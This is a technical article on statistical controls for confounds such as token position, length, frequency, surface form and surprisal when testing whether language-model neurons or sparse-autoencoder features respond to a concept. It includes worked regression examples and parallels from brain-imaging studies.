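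The first token needs separate treatment. It has no context before it, and attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions, often direct all their attention to it. Many models also receive a special marker before the text begins. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to this marker, and Voita and colleagues excluded it from their search for token detectors because many neurons activated mostly on it. The simplest precaution is to record no activations at the first token, and to either use the marker in every input or omit it from all of them. Otherwise, a unit that simply responds to the first token can look concept-selective if a template such as "___ worried her" puts the concept nouns first while the control nouns appear later in their sentences.

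Absolute position counts tokens from the start of the input, and relative position counts them from another point, such as the start of the sentence. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position and, as expected, some of their units track it. Many newer models, including Llama, encode the distance between tokens instead. They may have fewer units tied to an exact position, but they still process the first token differently from the rest. A researcher can test which kind of position a unit tracks by putting the same neutral sentences in front of every input, which changes each word's absolute position but not its place in its own sentence.

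People sometimes record position as a fraction of the text's length. This makes little sense for a left-to-right model, because the halfway point could be the tenth token or the five-hundredth, and the model has no access to later tokens.

### Length

For the same reason, a unit's activation at the tenth token is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens. Only the number of tokens up to the read position can matter, and that number is the absolute position. Adjusting for total length would add a variable that cannot affect the activation. If the researcher records at the last token, total length and position are equal, so a regression needs only one of them.

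Total length can matter in a model that reads in both directions, such as BERT. It also matters if the researcher pools a unit's activations, combining them across all tokens of a text into one number. Pooling can make the unit appear to respond to length when it does not.

A unit's average activation over a sentence can depend on the sentence's length. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features from the model Gemma 2 2B, averaged over the tokens of each sentence, to predict the brain activity of people listening to 200 sentences. Two of the features, 44 and 71, are active on the first token. If such a feature has an activation of 6 there and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.6 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.4 in a sentence of 15, so the average falls as the number of tokens rises.

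All of their sentences had the same number of words, so the token count depended on how many words the tokenizer split, and it mostly splits rare ones. Averaging therefore turned Feature 44, a first-token feature, into a measure of rare vocabulary. It was one of the two features their models selected most often for the brain's language regions, even though the models already included average surprise as a predictor. In a test for disease selectivity, Feature 44 would have a lower average on sentences with long medical terms, which a researcher could easily mistake for a response to disease.

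Sums have the opposite problem. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the sum of activations over a sentence encodes its length, even in GPT2-XL with random weights. The activation function turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, so each further token tends to add to the total. The maximum also tends to rise with length, because a longer text gives a unit more chances to reach a high value. Reading the activation at a single position avoids these problems. A researcher who has to pool should compare texts with the same number of tokens.

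### Surface form

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in each. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their criterion. To find out what such neurons respond to, they ran several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a label y of 1 or 0, according to whether it contains a digit, for example. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation v that the label explains:

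1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(v | y = 0) + β × σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on the token "on" and 0 on all others, with an SD of 0.1 in both cases. If "on" makes up 1% of the text, a label that is 1 for "on" and 0 for every other token explains 80% of the variance in activation. If the neuron had the same averages and SDs for a token that made up 0.01% of the text, the corresponding label would explain only 4%. A low score on ordinary text therefore does not rule out a detector for a rare token, such as part of a disease name. A sample in which the token is common gives a fairer test.

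The most common type Gurnee and colleagues found was the unigram neuron, which is active almost only when the current token is a particular word or word part. These were mostly in the first two layers. Many neurons in the fifth to seventh layers responded instead to the previous token, for example to whether it contained a comma. A neuron that responds to a preceding comma could be mistaken for a disease detector if the disease names come from lists ("asthma, diabetes, gout") and the control nouns do not. They also found a neuron that is active throughout medical text such as PubMed abstracts. It would appear selective for disease in almost any comparison of disease sentences with everyday ones.

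Tokenizers usually attach the preceding space to a word, so "on" can be four different tokens, with or without the space and with or without a capital. Of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, only some distinguished between these variants. If a researcher feeds in disease names on their own but takes control nouns from the middle of sentences, the two sets will contain different kinds of token.

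Changing a word's capitalization is a weak test, however. Voita and colleagues defined a token detector as a neuron that is active at least 95% of the time when one of a group of one to five tokens is present. The group also had to explain at least 95% of the neuron's activations. They found 5,351 such neurons in the largest OPT model. Most detected several variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", so changing the capitals would not change their response. Replacing the word with a synonym is more likely to expose them. In Ait Hou and Hwa's more recent comparison of nine models, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning, which suggests that the problem is not limited to OPT and GPT-2.

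If a word has several tokens, the researcher has to choose how to measure the unit's response to it. Ait Hou and Hwa used the last token, where a left-to-right model has received the whole word. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over the word's tokens, which dilutes a response that occurs at only one of them. Either way, the number of tokens in the word should be a covariate.

The template used to present a word should also be treated as a possible confound. Tikhomirova and Wulff recorded activations for each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word ___?", and in 50 natural sentences, averaging the activations across the sentences. Adding context improved the recovery of all 58 word properties. Changing the method also shifted which layers seemed to contain the information, by about as much as changing the model did.

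### Surprise

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it given the preceding text. The surprisal of a word with several tokens is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Rare words tend to have high surprisal, but context matters too. For example, "pneumonia" is easy to predict after "the X-ray confirmed that she had" and hard to predict after "for dessert we had".

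Stolfo and colleagues provide evidence that some units respond to predictability. They gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, and the model predicted the second copy far better than the first. They tracked six entropy neurons, which regulate how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Four of the six changed their average activation considerably on the second copy, although the words were the same. The second copy also came later in the input, but position was not the main cause of the change, because when Stolfo and colleagues disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the activation of the neuron they studied most closely fell almost to its level on the first copy.

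These neurons relate to the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is distinct from its surprise at the current one. A researcher can compute both from the output of the model under test, without extra model runs. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), a study of brain recordings, used a substitute based only on word frequency where the model's own surprisal was unavailable, and excluded that substitute from claims about particular models. Such a substitute adds no control beyond the frequency covariate. It is less clear whether to adjust for surprise at all, since surprise may itself be a consequence of the concept.

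### A parallel from brain prediction

Brain research shows that simple covariates like these can explain much of an impressive result. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues used language models' internal activations to predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. GPT2-XL predicted it best, which some researchers took as a sign that the brain also works by predicting the next word.

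Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data, concentrating on two experiments in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. The experiments had 384 and 243 sentences, with nine and six participants. To predict the response to each sentence, they used its position in the passage (as a category), its length in words, and the sum of static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. They fitted regressions with and without GPT2-XL and tested them on passages that had played no part in the fitting. The measure of interest was

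Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT2-XL

where R² is the share of variance in brain activity that a set of predictors explains in the test passages. Ω is then the share of GPT2-XL's predictive success that the simple features also account for.

| Simple features | Ω, experiment 1 | Ω, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
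| The same, plus word senses and syntax | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For GPT2-XL with random weights, position and length alone accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the explained variance. This removed the main reason for thinking that the architecture is brain-like even before training. The conclusion for the trained model is more modest because static word vectors contain a good deal of meaning, so the 81% and 90% are not entirely due to confounds. These percentages are also shares of a small amount, since GPT2-XL by itself explained only 3% to 4% of the variance.

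A reviewer of a follow-up manuscript argued in *Open reviews* (2025) that the methodological criticisms were correct but that readers might overgeneralise them. The reviewer noted that the datasets were small and unusual, that the analysis covered only some brain locations, and that many other groups had controlled for word rate since at least 2016.

The published version, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), limits its conclusions to the three datasets. In the reading data, position, word rate and static vectors accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80%. In the third dataset, of people listening to stories, they accounted for nearly 100%, but Feghhi and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL predicted that dataset no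 better than chance. The main results held for three other language models. Hadidi and colleagues add that position may partly be a proxy for linguistic content, for example if the passages tend to present information in the same order.

Two later preprints by Jia tested other material. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports that none of the tested representations met its criteria for alignment and that the controls explained the apparent successes. The second preprint, a study of natural speech and text, found that language models outperformed the nuisance variables and other matched controls in 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer, dataset and measure. The simple covariates therefore do not explain everything, but a good prediction score is weak evidence unless the analysis includes them.

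### Coding and plotting the covariates

How well an analysis controls for a covariate depends on how it models that covariate. A straight line is enough if the activation changes at a constant rate with the covariate. If the relation is curved, a spline (a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces) can fit it. Treating the covariate as categorical gives each value its own average, which suits properties with no natural order, such as the template.

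Plotting activation against the covariate, with the two classes in different colours, helps with this choice and can also reveal a confound. In the first version of the invented example, where disease has no effect, the diseases and the everyday nouns would scatter around the same sloping line, with the diseases further along it. If the unit responded to disease as well as rarity, the diseases would scatter around a higher line.

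| Covariate | Coding | Diagnostic plot |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token and of the word | log₁₀(count + 1); a spline if the relation bends | Activation against log frequency, by class |
| Position | Exclude the first token; a spline for the rest | Average activation at each position |
| Length, if activations are pooled or the model reads in both directions | Log or spline of the number of tokens | Activation against number of tokens, by class |
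| Surface form | Categories for leading space, capitals, tokens per word, preceding punctuation and template | Spread of activations in each category, by class |
| Surprise | Already a logarithm; summed over the word's tokens; a spline if the relation bends | Activation against surprise, by class |

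## Regressing activation on the concept and the nuisance covariates

Once every input has a value for each covariate, a regression can compare inputs with and without the concept at equal values of those covariates. For input i, the model is

Aᵢ = α + β × Dᵢ + γ₁ × Z₁ᵢ + … + γₖ × Zₖᵢ + eᵢ

A is the activation, D is the concept label (1 if the input contains the concept, 0 if not), and Z₁ to Zₖ are the nuisance covariates. The error e corresponds to the noise in the invented example. Least squares finds the values of α, β and the γs that minimize the sum of squared errors.

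β is the expected difference in activation between an input with the concept and an input without it that has the same value on every covariate. This is the like-for-like difference, provided that the model contains the right covariates in the right form. β offers no protection against covariates that the researcher left out, and a large β is not evidence that the network uses the unit. It is also an average, so the concept may raise the activation in some sentences and do nothing in others.

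In the invented example, rarity is the only covariate, and the unit's rule has no term for disease. The comparison of averages gave a difference of 0.5 with t = 8.9. With rarity in the regression, the typical result is:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease label (β) | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Rarity (γ) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10 |

The regression removes the spurious effect but does not prove that disease has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for β is about −0.14 to 0.14, so the data are also compatible with a true effect of 0.1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would require about 3,100 words like these, or half as many if the researcher matched the words on rarity.

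### Removing the covariates from both sides

Researchers often split this regression into steps. They "regress out" the covariates first, and then analyse what is left. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes how to do this correctly. It bears the names of economists who published on it in 1933 and 1963, though *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known the result since 1907. The steps are:

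1. Regress the activation on the covariates and keep the residuals, which are the part of the activation that the covariates do not predict.
2. Regress the concept label on the covariates and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the residuals from step 1 on the residuals from step 2.

The slope in step 3 equals β exactly for any dataset. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) gives a short proof in matrix form. The proof takes each term of the model and subtracts the part that the covariates predict. The covariates predict themselves perfectly, so their terms vanish, leaving a regression of the residual activation on the residual label with the same β.

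In the example, the regression in step 2 predicts a label of 0.75 for a word as rare as the average disease name, so a disease that rare has a residual of 0.25. It predicts 0.25 for a word as common as the average everyday noun, so a disease that common has a residual of 0.75. Common diseases and rare nouns therefore have the most influence on β, because they let the regression distinguish the effect of disease from the effect of rarity.

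A common mistake is to skip step 2 and remove the covariates from the activation alone. In the version of the example where disease has a true effect of 0.2, the activation rises by 0.30 per unit of rarity across all 400 words, not by 0.25, because rarer words are more often diseases and the slope therefore includes part of the disease effect. Subtracting 0.30 × Z then removes 0.6 of the raw difference of 0.7, leaving an estimate of 0.1.

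| Rarity removed from | Estimated effect | Reported standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.056 | 12.5 |
| Activation only | 0.1 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| Label only | 0.2 | 0.093 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.071 | 2.8 |

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also notes, in discussing the theorem, that the covariates must be removed from the predictor but need not be removed from the outcome. Removing them from both is still better, because it takes the variation due to rarity out of the noise.

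Removing the covariates from the activation alone multiplies β by 1 − R²_D, where R²_D is the share of the label's variance that the covariates explain (here 0.5). A true effect of zero stays zero, so a researcher who tries the procedure on a unit with no selectivity will not notice anything wrong. But with this procedure, a test at p < 0.05 would miss the effect of 0.2 about half the time, compared with 19% of the time for the full regression.

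The mistake does less damage when the researcher only wants to know whether an association survives. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026) fitted probes that relate a language model's activations to individual readers' EEG recordings. It then regressed log word frequency, word length, sentence position and surprisal out of each EEG measure and retrained the probes on the residuals. For one measure, the correlation fell only from 0.183 to 0.169. If the covariates remained in the activations, the lower figure would, if anything, understate the surviving association. To find what one representation of concepts explained beyond a rival, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) removed the rival from both the brain responses and the representation before relating the two.

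Step 3 also underestimates the standard errors. The software doesn't account for the covariates fitted in steps 1 and 2, so it overestimates the degrees of freedom. With 400 inputs and 50 fitted covariate terms, the standard error is about 7% too small. Fitting the whole model in one regression avoids both this error and the larger mistake.

### Variance that the concept and the covariates share

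The concept's unique R² is how much adding the concept label to a regression that already contains the covariates raises R². Its partial R² is this rise divided by the fraction of variance that the covariates leave unexplained.

The table below gives these quantities for three invented units, using the same 400 words. The first is the original unit, which responds only to rarity. The second responds only to disease, with activation = 0.5 × D + noise (SD 0.559). The third responds to rarity and also has the disease effect of 0.2.

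| Share of variance in activation | Rarity only | Disease only | Rarity and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the disease label alone | 16.7% | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| Explained by rarity alone | 33.3% | 8.3% | 41.4% |
| Explained by both together | 33.3% | 16.7% | 42.5% |
| Unique to the label | 0% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unique to rarity | 16.7% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Shared | 16.7% | 8.3% | 27.0% |

The label alone explains 16.7% of the variance in both of the first two units, although only one of them responds to disease. Gurnee and colleagues computed the measure in this first row when they scored neurons against one label at a time. Adding rarity to the regression separates the two units, because the label's unique share of the variance is 0% in one and 8.3% in the other.

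The shared variance is what either predictor could explain if the other were absent. It comes entirely from rarity in the first unit and entirely from disease in the second, but we know this only because we wrote the units' rules. A regression cannot identify the source, because disease and rarity vary together in the shared part and either one explains it equally well.

Some researchers divide the shared part anyway. Shapley values, for example, average a predictor's contribution over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression. For the first unit, disease explains 16.7% of the variance if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 8.3%, even though the unit does not respond to disease. Reporting the shared part separately is safer.

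The unique share can also make a real effect look negligible. In the third unit, the disease effect is 0.4 times the noise SD, yet its unique share is only 1.1% and its partial R² 2.0%. If disease and rarity were uncorrelated, the same effect would explain twice as much variance. A small unique share may therefore reflect the choice of inputs as much as the unit, and β with its confidence interval summarizes the effect's size better.

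The variance inflation factor measures how much the overlap costs in precision:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²_D)

Here the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 2. The standard error grows by the square root of the VIF, the factor of 1.41 that made adjustment less precise than matching. Ordinary word properties can easily overlap this much. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), word frequency and word length were correlated at −0.7, which gives a VIF of about 2 if they are the only two predictors. The paper regressed the squared error of a prediction for each token on such properties. When length was left out of the regression, frequency had a significantly negative coefficient, largely because infrequent words are long.

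A high VIF means that, in these inputs, the concept label varies little independently of the covariates. This makes β less precise but does not bias it, and the remedy is more inputs or better-chosen ones. Dropping a covariate that overlaps with the concept would lower the standard error but bring the confound back. Two covariates, such as word frequency and token frequency, may be so similar that their coefficients are useless, but this does not make β less precise unless they also predict the label better together.

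### Curves and interactions

The calculations so far assume that activation changes linearly with rarity. Suppose instead that activation jumps by 0.73 once a word is rarer than the midpoint between the two class means, and that neither rarity nor disease has any other effect. The raw difference between the classes is again 0.5. A regression with a linear term for rarity leaves a disease coefficient of about 0.15, nearly twice its standard error. With four times as many words, the standard error would be about half as large, and most researchers would report that the unit detects disease.

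Linear adjustment can also err in the opposite direction. If the unit responds only to words rarer than the average disease name, in proportion to how much rarer they are, linear adjustment gives disease a negative coefficient about a third as large as the raw difference. A spline would remove most of the error in both cases. It uses a few more degrees of freedom, which matters little with 400 words. If β changes substantially when a spline replaces the straight line, the linear result was unreliable.

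*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) used matching instead of a fitted curve to test sparse-autoencoder features in a model of particle-detector data. It first ranked features by how well they separated events with and without a concept. It then repeated the comparison on events matched on five nuisance variables, including total charge and direction, and required features to pass the same threshold.

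Even with the right curve for rarity, the model above assumes that disease adds the same amount to the activation at every level of rarity. But a unit might respond to diseases only when their names are rare. Suppose disease adds 0.4 to the activation for words rarer than the midpoint and nothing for more common words, on top of the usual 0.25 × Z. The regression then gives β ≈ 0.24, which is too low for the rarer words and too high for the more common ones.

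An interaction term lets the effect of the concept vary with a covariate:

A = α + β × D + γ × Z + δ × D × (Z − m) + e

Here δ is the change in the disease effect for each additional unit of rarity, and β is the disease effect at rarity m. Without m, β would be the effect at Z = 0, the rarity of a word that makes up an entire text. Choosing m near the middle of the data, where both classes have words, gives β a useful meaning.

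In the example, the standard error of δ is about 0.05, so the regression could detect a moderate interaction. Testing every covariate for interactions would produce false positives, so the researcher should choose plausible ones in advance, such as rarity and template for a disease unit. If an interaction is large, the researcher should make a narrower claim than "the unit responds to diseases".

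### Units that are mostly zero

Sparse-autoencoder features are rarely active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 or 8,192 features on two Pythia models and allowed 32 features to be active on each token, so the average feature was active on about 0.5% or 0.4% of tokens, respectively. Ordinary neurons can behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that recur across separately trained models usually receive a negative input to their activation function, which keeps their output near zero, but occasionally receive a large positive one.

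Least squares still estimates the difference in average activation correctly for such a unit, but that difference can be zero even when the unit responds differently to the two classes. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of everyday nouns, with an average activation of 2 when active, and on 20% of disease names, with an average of 1 when active. The overall average is 0.2 in both classes, so β is zero, although the feature is active twice as often on disease names.

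A two-part model treats these as separate outcomes:

1. A logistic regression predicts whether the unit is active from the concept label and the covariates. Its coefficient for the label is the change in the log odds of being active.
2. A linear regression, fitted only to inputs on which the unit is active, predicts how strong the activation is from the same variables.

In this example, the first part would show that disease makes the feature active more often, and the second that it makes the feature less strongly active. The model separates frequency from strength, which a single score may combine. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, ranks features by Cohen's d multiplied by how often the feature is active. A feature with d = 2 that is active 10% of the time gets the same score as one with d = 0.5 that is active 40% of the time.

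The second part should be read cautiously because the concept itself affects which inputs are included. Suppose the feature activates when the sum of several contributions, including one from disease, exceeds a threshold. A disease name then needs less support from the rest of the sentence, so the comparison includes disease names with weak support but leaves out other nouns with equally weak support. As a result, the concept can seem to have no effect on strength, or even a negative one, although it always pushes the activation up. For a neuron, the researcher can avoid this problem by regressing the input to the activation function instead of its output.

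The number of active inputs also limits what either part can estimate. A feature active on 0.5% of words would be active on about two of the 400 in the example, far too few for a regression with covariates. To avoid a related shortage, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* scored a concept only if it occurred at least 60 times in the relevant data. If the feature is active on 30 diseases and no nouns, the logistic coefficient has no finite estimate. A mild penalty on the coefficients solves this.

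### Penalties and training folds

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity it minimises. This penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, which makes predictions more stable when there are many predictors. But it also shrinks the nuisance covariates' coefficients, so the regression removes too little of their influence.

In the version of the example without a disease effect, suppose the penalty applies only to rarity and λ = 100. The rarity coefficient shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20, so rarity accounts for only 0.4 of the raw difference of 0.5, and the regression attributes the remaining 0.1 to disease. Cross-validation does not prevent this error. It chooses λ by how well the model predicts data left out of the fit, and a model can predict well while assigning an effect to the wrong variable.

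When there are only a few covariates, the simplest solution is to leave them unpenalised. If there are hundreds, such as the dimensions of a word vector, the researcher can at least check whether β changes as λ gets smaller.

Having many predictors also inflates R². Adding 50 columns of random numbers to the regression of the 400 words would raise R² by about 8 percentage points. Researchers therefore often fit the model on one part of the data, the training fold, and compute R² on the rest. The unique share is then the held-out R² of the full model minus that of the model without the concept. It can be negative if the label only helped to fit noise.

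Every step that learns from the data has to take place inside the training fold, including removing the covariates, placing the bends of a spline and choosing λ. If a researcher regresses rarity out of the activations for all 400 words before splitting them, the test words' activations help build the model being tested. The correct procedure is to estimate the rarity slopes from the training words alone and apply them unchanged to the test words.

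*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) followed this procedure for λ when it predicted brain activity from sparse-autoencoder features. It held out whole stories and chose λ within each training fold, separately for each set of features. A shared λ that suits the full model may worsen the smaller model's predictions and so exaggerate the unique share. Holding out whole stories prevents neighbouring moments from being split between training and test data. Similarly, sentences that contain the same disease name belong in one fold.

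### The same regression in brain research

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem because they often cannot control the natural speech or film they present. For *Brain Treebank*, Wang, Yaari and colleagues (2024) recorded from 1,688 electrodes in the brains of ten young epilepsy patients while they watched Hollywood films. The patients heard about 223,000 words. For each word, the researchers compiled 16 visual, auditory and language features by their count, including brightness, number of faces, volume, pitch, surprisal, part of speech and position in the sentence. They then used these features in a regression to predict an electrode's average response in the half second after the word began.

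One electrode responded more strongly to the first word of a sentence than to later words. People may start sentences more loudly, so Wang and colleagues tested loud and quiet words separately, and the effect of position persisted in both. Testing them separately also checks for an interaction, meaning whether the effect of position depends on loudness. With all the features in the model, position had the third-largest coefficient for this electrode. The same analysis across all electrodes identified 235. In a separate test, 244 electrodes still responded to words after the researchers controlled for the audio and visual features.

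Wang and colleagues measure a feature's contribution by the absolute size of its coefficient. This works only if the features are on comparable scales, because measuring volume in different units would change its coefficient but not its importance. Correlations among the features also make the coefficients less certain, since weight can shift between two highly correlated features from one sample to the next.

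Brain-imaging studies often put the covariates in a baseline model and measure how much adding the variables of interest improves it. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics*, did this with fMRI scans of 51 people listening to an audiobook. Their baseline contained loudness, word onset times, and word frequency. They then added representations from language models trained on text stripped of either its grammar or its content words, and measured the increase in the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.

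Both kinds of representation improved predictions across a broad network in both hemispheres. The regions where each did best overlapped less on the left. The overlap between the top 10% of locations for grammar and for meaning was 0.14 or 0.20 there, depending on the model, compared with 0.52 or 0.60 on the right (1 would be complete overlap). But Pasquiou and colleagues measured each improvement against the baseline rather than against the other representation, so both improvements include whatever variance the two representations share. The baseline also had no term for a word's position in its sentence, which Wang and colleagues found can affect the brain's response.

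### Regressions on language-model activations

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied this approach to the activations of language and speech models. They used regression to predict the activations from several sets of properties at once, whereas most researchers train a classifier to predict a property from the activations. They then removed one set at a time and measured the rise in unexplained variance, which is the removed set's unique R².

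The two directions can give very different results, because a property can be easy to recover from activations while explaining little of their variation. In one layer of the speech model wav2vec2, a classifier identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over all speakers. The best result for identifying speech sounds was 70.3%. Yet in every layer, removing speaker identity from the regression raised the unexplained variance less than removing the speech sounds did.

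For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens and two sets of properties. The lexical set was a 100-dimensional static word vector. The syntactic set contained the word's part of speech, grammatical role, depth in the syntax tree and position in the sentence, along with the sentence's length. Removing either set raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical set raised it more. They conclude that these models encode syntax beyond what the words explain.

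This conclusion depends on including the nuisance covariates, position and length, in the syntactic set, because removing syntax then also removes position. The word vectors could not replace that information, since they explained only about 1% of the variance in position. BERT receives an explicit signal for each token's position, so at least part of the apparent contribution of syntax may be a response to position. Keeping position and length in both regressions and removing only the grammatical properties would show whether those properties contribute anything further.

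The comparison between lexical and syntactic properties is also uncertain, because a set with more columns can explain more variance just by describing its subject in more detail. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a test on wav2vec2, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. They advise caution in ranking the sets. Their scores also cover a whole layer, so one selective unit among hundreds would barely affect them. To test a single unit, the same regression can be run with that unit's activation as the outcome.

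*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed one unit at a time from a small network trained to repeat words, then regressed the resulting errors on properties of the word, including length and frequency. Word length had a significant effect on errors after the removal of unit 49 or unit 31, while frequency had no significant effect for any unit. Without unit 49, the network tended to stop before the end of a word. Ten networks trained from other random starting points each had a unit whose removal produced a similar length effect. This regression predicts the network's errors, not the unit's activation, so it concerns what the network uses the unit for.

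*When More Becomes Less* (2026) put a concept label and word frequency in the same regression, though its outcome was a property of whole models. It regressed how much the effect of repeating a word decays on the word's category, its log frequency, the model and the sentence frame. The decay was slightly smaller for common words, changing by −0.036 with each tenfold increase in frequency (t = −3.5). With standard errors that allowed for repeated measurements of the same word, no category differed significantly from the reference category, so the paper draws no conclusions about individual categories.

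## When adjustment misleads: noisy covariates, wrong controls and missing overlap

In the invented example, adjusting for rarity removed the whole spurious effect because the researcher knew the exact rarity of every word. In practice, the researcher only has word counts from a corpus, which measure rarity imperfectly. Adjusting for these counts leaves part of the effect of rarity in the disease coefficient. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

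### Noisy covariates

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings to illustrate the problem. Both rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature reduced their correlation from 0.49 to −0.02.

They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning 40% of their variance came from the temperature and the rest was error. Controlling for the ratings left a correlation of 0.33 between ice cream and drowning (p < 0.001). Ice cream appeared to have its own association with drowning in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

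Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly find an effect in more typical studies. In every row below, the covariate fully explains the association between predictor and outcome, and the predictor and covariate are equally reliable. The correlation shown is between the covariate and each of the other two variables.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
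|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate is highest in the largest studies, even though their correlations are the weakest. To see why, suppose the unit in the invented example responds only to rarity, and the corpus counts add random error of variance 1, so the researcher adjusts for W = Z + error.

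1. Within each class, Z has a variance of 1 and W has a variance of 2. The reliability of W within the classes is therefore 0.5.
2. The error is unrelated to the activation, so the covariance of W with the activation is still 0.25. The slope on W is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, half the true slope.
3. The error averages out across words, so the classes still differ by 2 on W. Adjustment removes 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 from the raw difference of 0.5.
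4. The regression attributes the remaining 0.25 to disease.

The standard error is 0.065, so t = 3.8. With 4,000 words, the standard error falls to 0.021 and t rises to 12, but the coefficient is still 0.25 because more data makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

In general, the fraction of the spurious effect that remains is one minus the reliability:

| Reliability of rarity within the classes | Disease coefficient (true value 0) | t, 400 words | t, 4,000 words |
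|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.50 | 8.9 | 28.3 |

The relevant measure is W's reliability within the classes. The large difference between diseases and everyday nouns adds to W's true variance, which raises its reliability across all the words to 0.67.

Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives usually peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this peak to the assumption that the predictor and the covariate are equally reliable. Under that assumption, a very poor covariate can produce fewer false positives than a mediocre one because the predictor is also so noisy that the test can hardly detect anything. When the predictor is exact,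 a noisier covariate always leaves more confounding. Researchers usually know the concept label almost exactly, so they should prefer the more reliable measure of rarity.

Random error in a measured confounder can shrink the estimated concept effect as well as exaggerate it. In the simulations of *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, such error moved the estimate towards or away from zero, depending on the signs of the relationships between the variables. If disease words were rarer than the comparison words, and a unit responded to diseases but less strongly to rare words, incomplete adjustment for rarity would hide part of its response to diseases.

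Measurement error that differs between the classes can also cause over-adjustment. Suppose every disease name is ten times rarer in film subtitles than in the training data, while other nouns are equally common in both. The classes then differ by 3 on measured rarity. Adjustment subtracts 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from the raw difference of 0.5, leaving a disease coefficient of −0.25.

### Correcting for measurement error

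The simplest improvement is to average several measures of the same covariate. If two corpora have independent errors of variance 1, averaging their rarity values reduces the disease coefficient from 0.25 to 0.17. Averaging four such corpora would reduce it to 0.10.

An errors-in-variables correction restores the slope by dividing it by the reliability. Within each class, the values from the two corpora correlate at 0.5, which estimates the reliability of either one. The corrected slope is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25, and the adjustment then removes the full 0.5. The correction also raises the standard error from 0.065 to 0.094, even if the reliability is known exactly.

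A structural equation model does this in one step. It represents true rarity as an unobserved variable that causes all the measured values, estimates their error from how far they disagree, and relates the activation to the unobserved variable. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires that supposedly have three traits in common. In ordinary regressions, both versions of a shared trait often appeared to contribute separately to people's behaviour, but in the structural equation models they almost never did.

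These corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to one another, to the concept label and to the activation. Subtitles and novels both contain little medical writing, so their counts would share an error. The counts would agree closely, so the researcher would overestimate their reliability, and the correction would be too small or even in the wrong direction. A corpus of encyclopedia articles or scientific abstracts would be a better second source.

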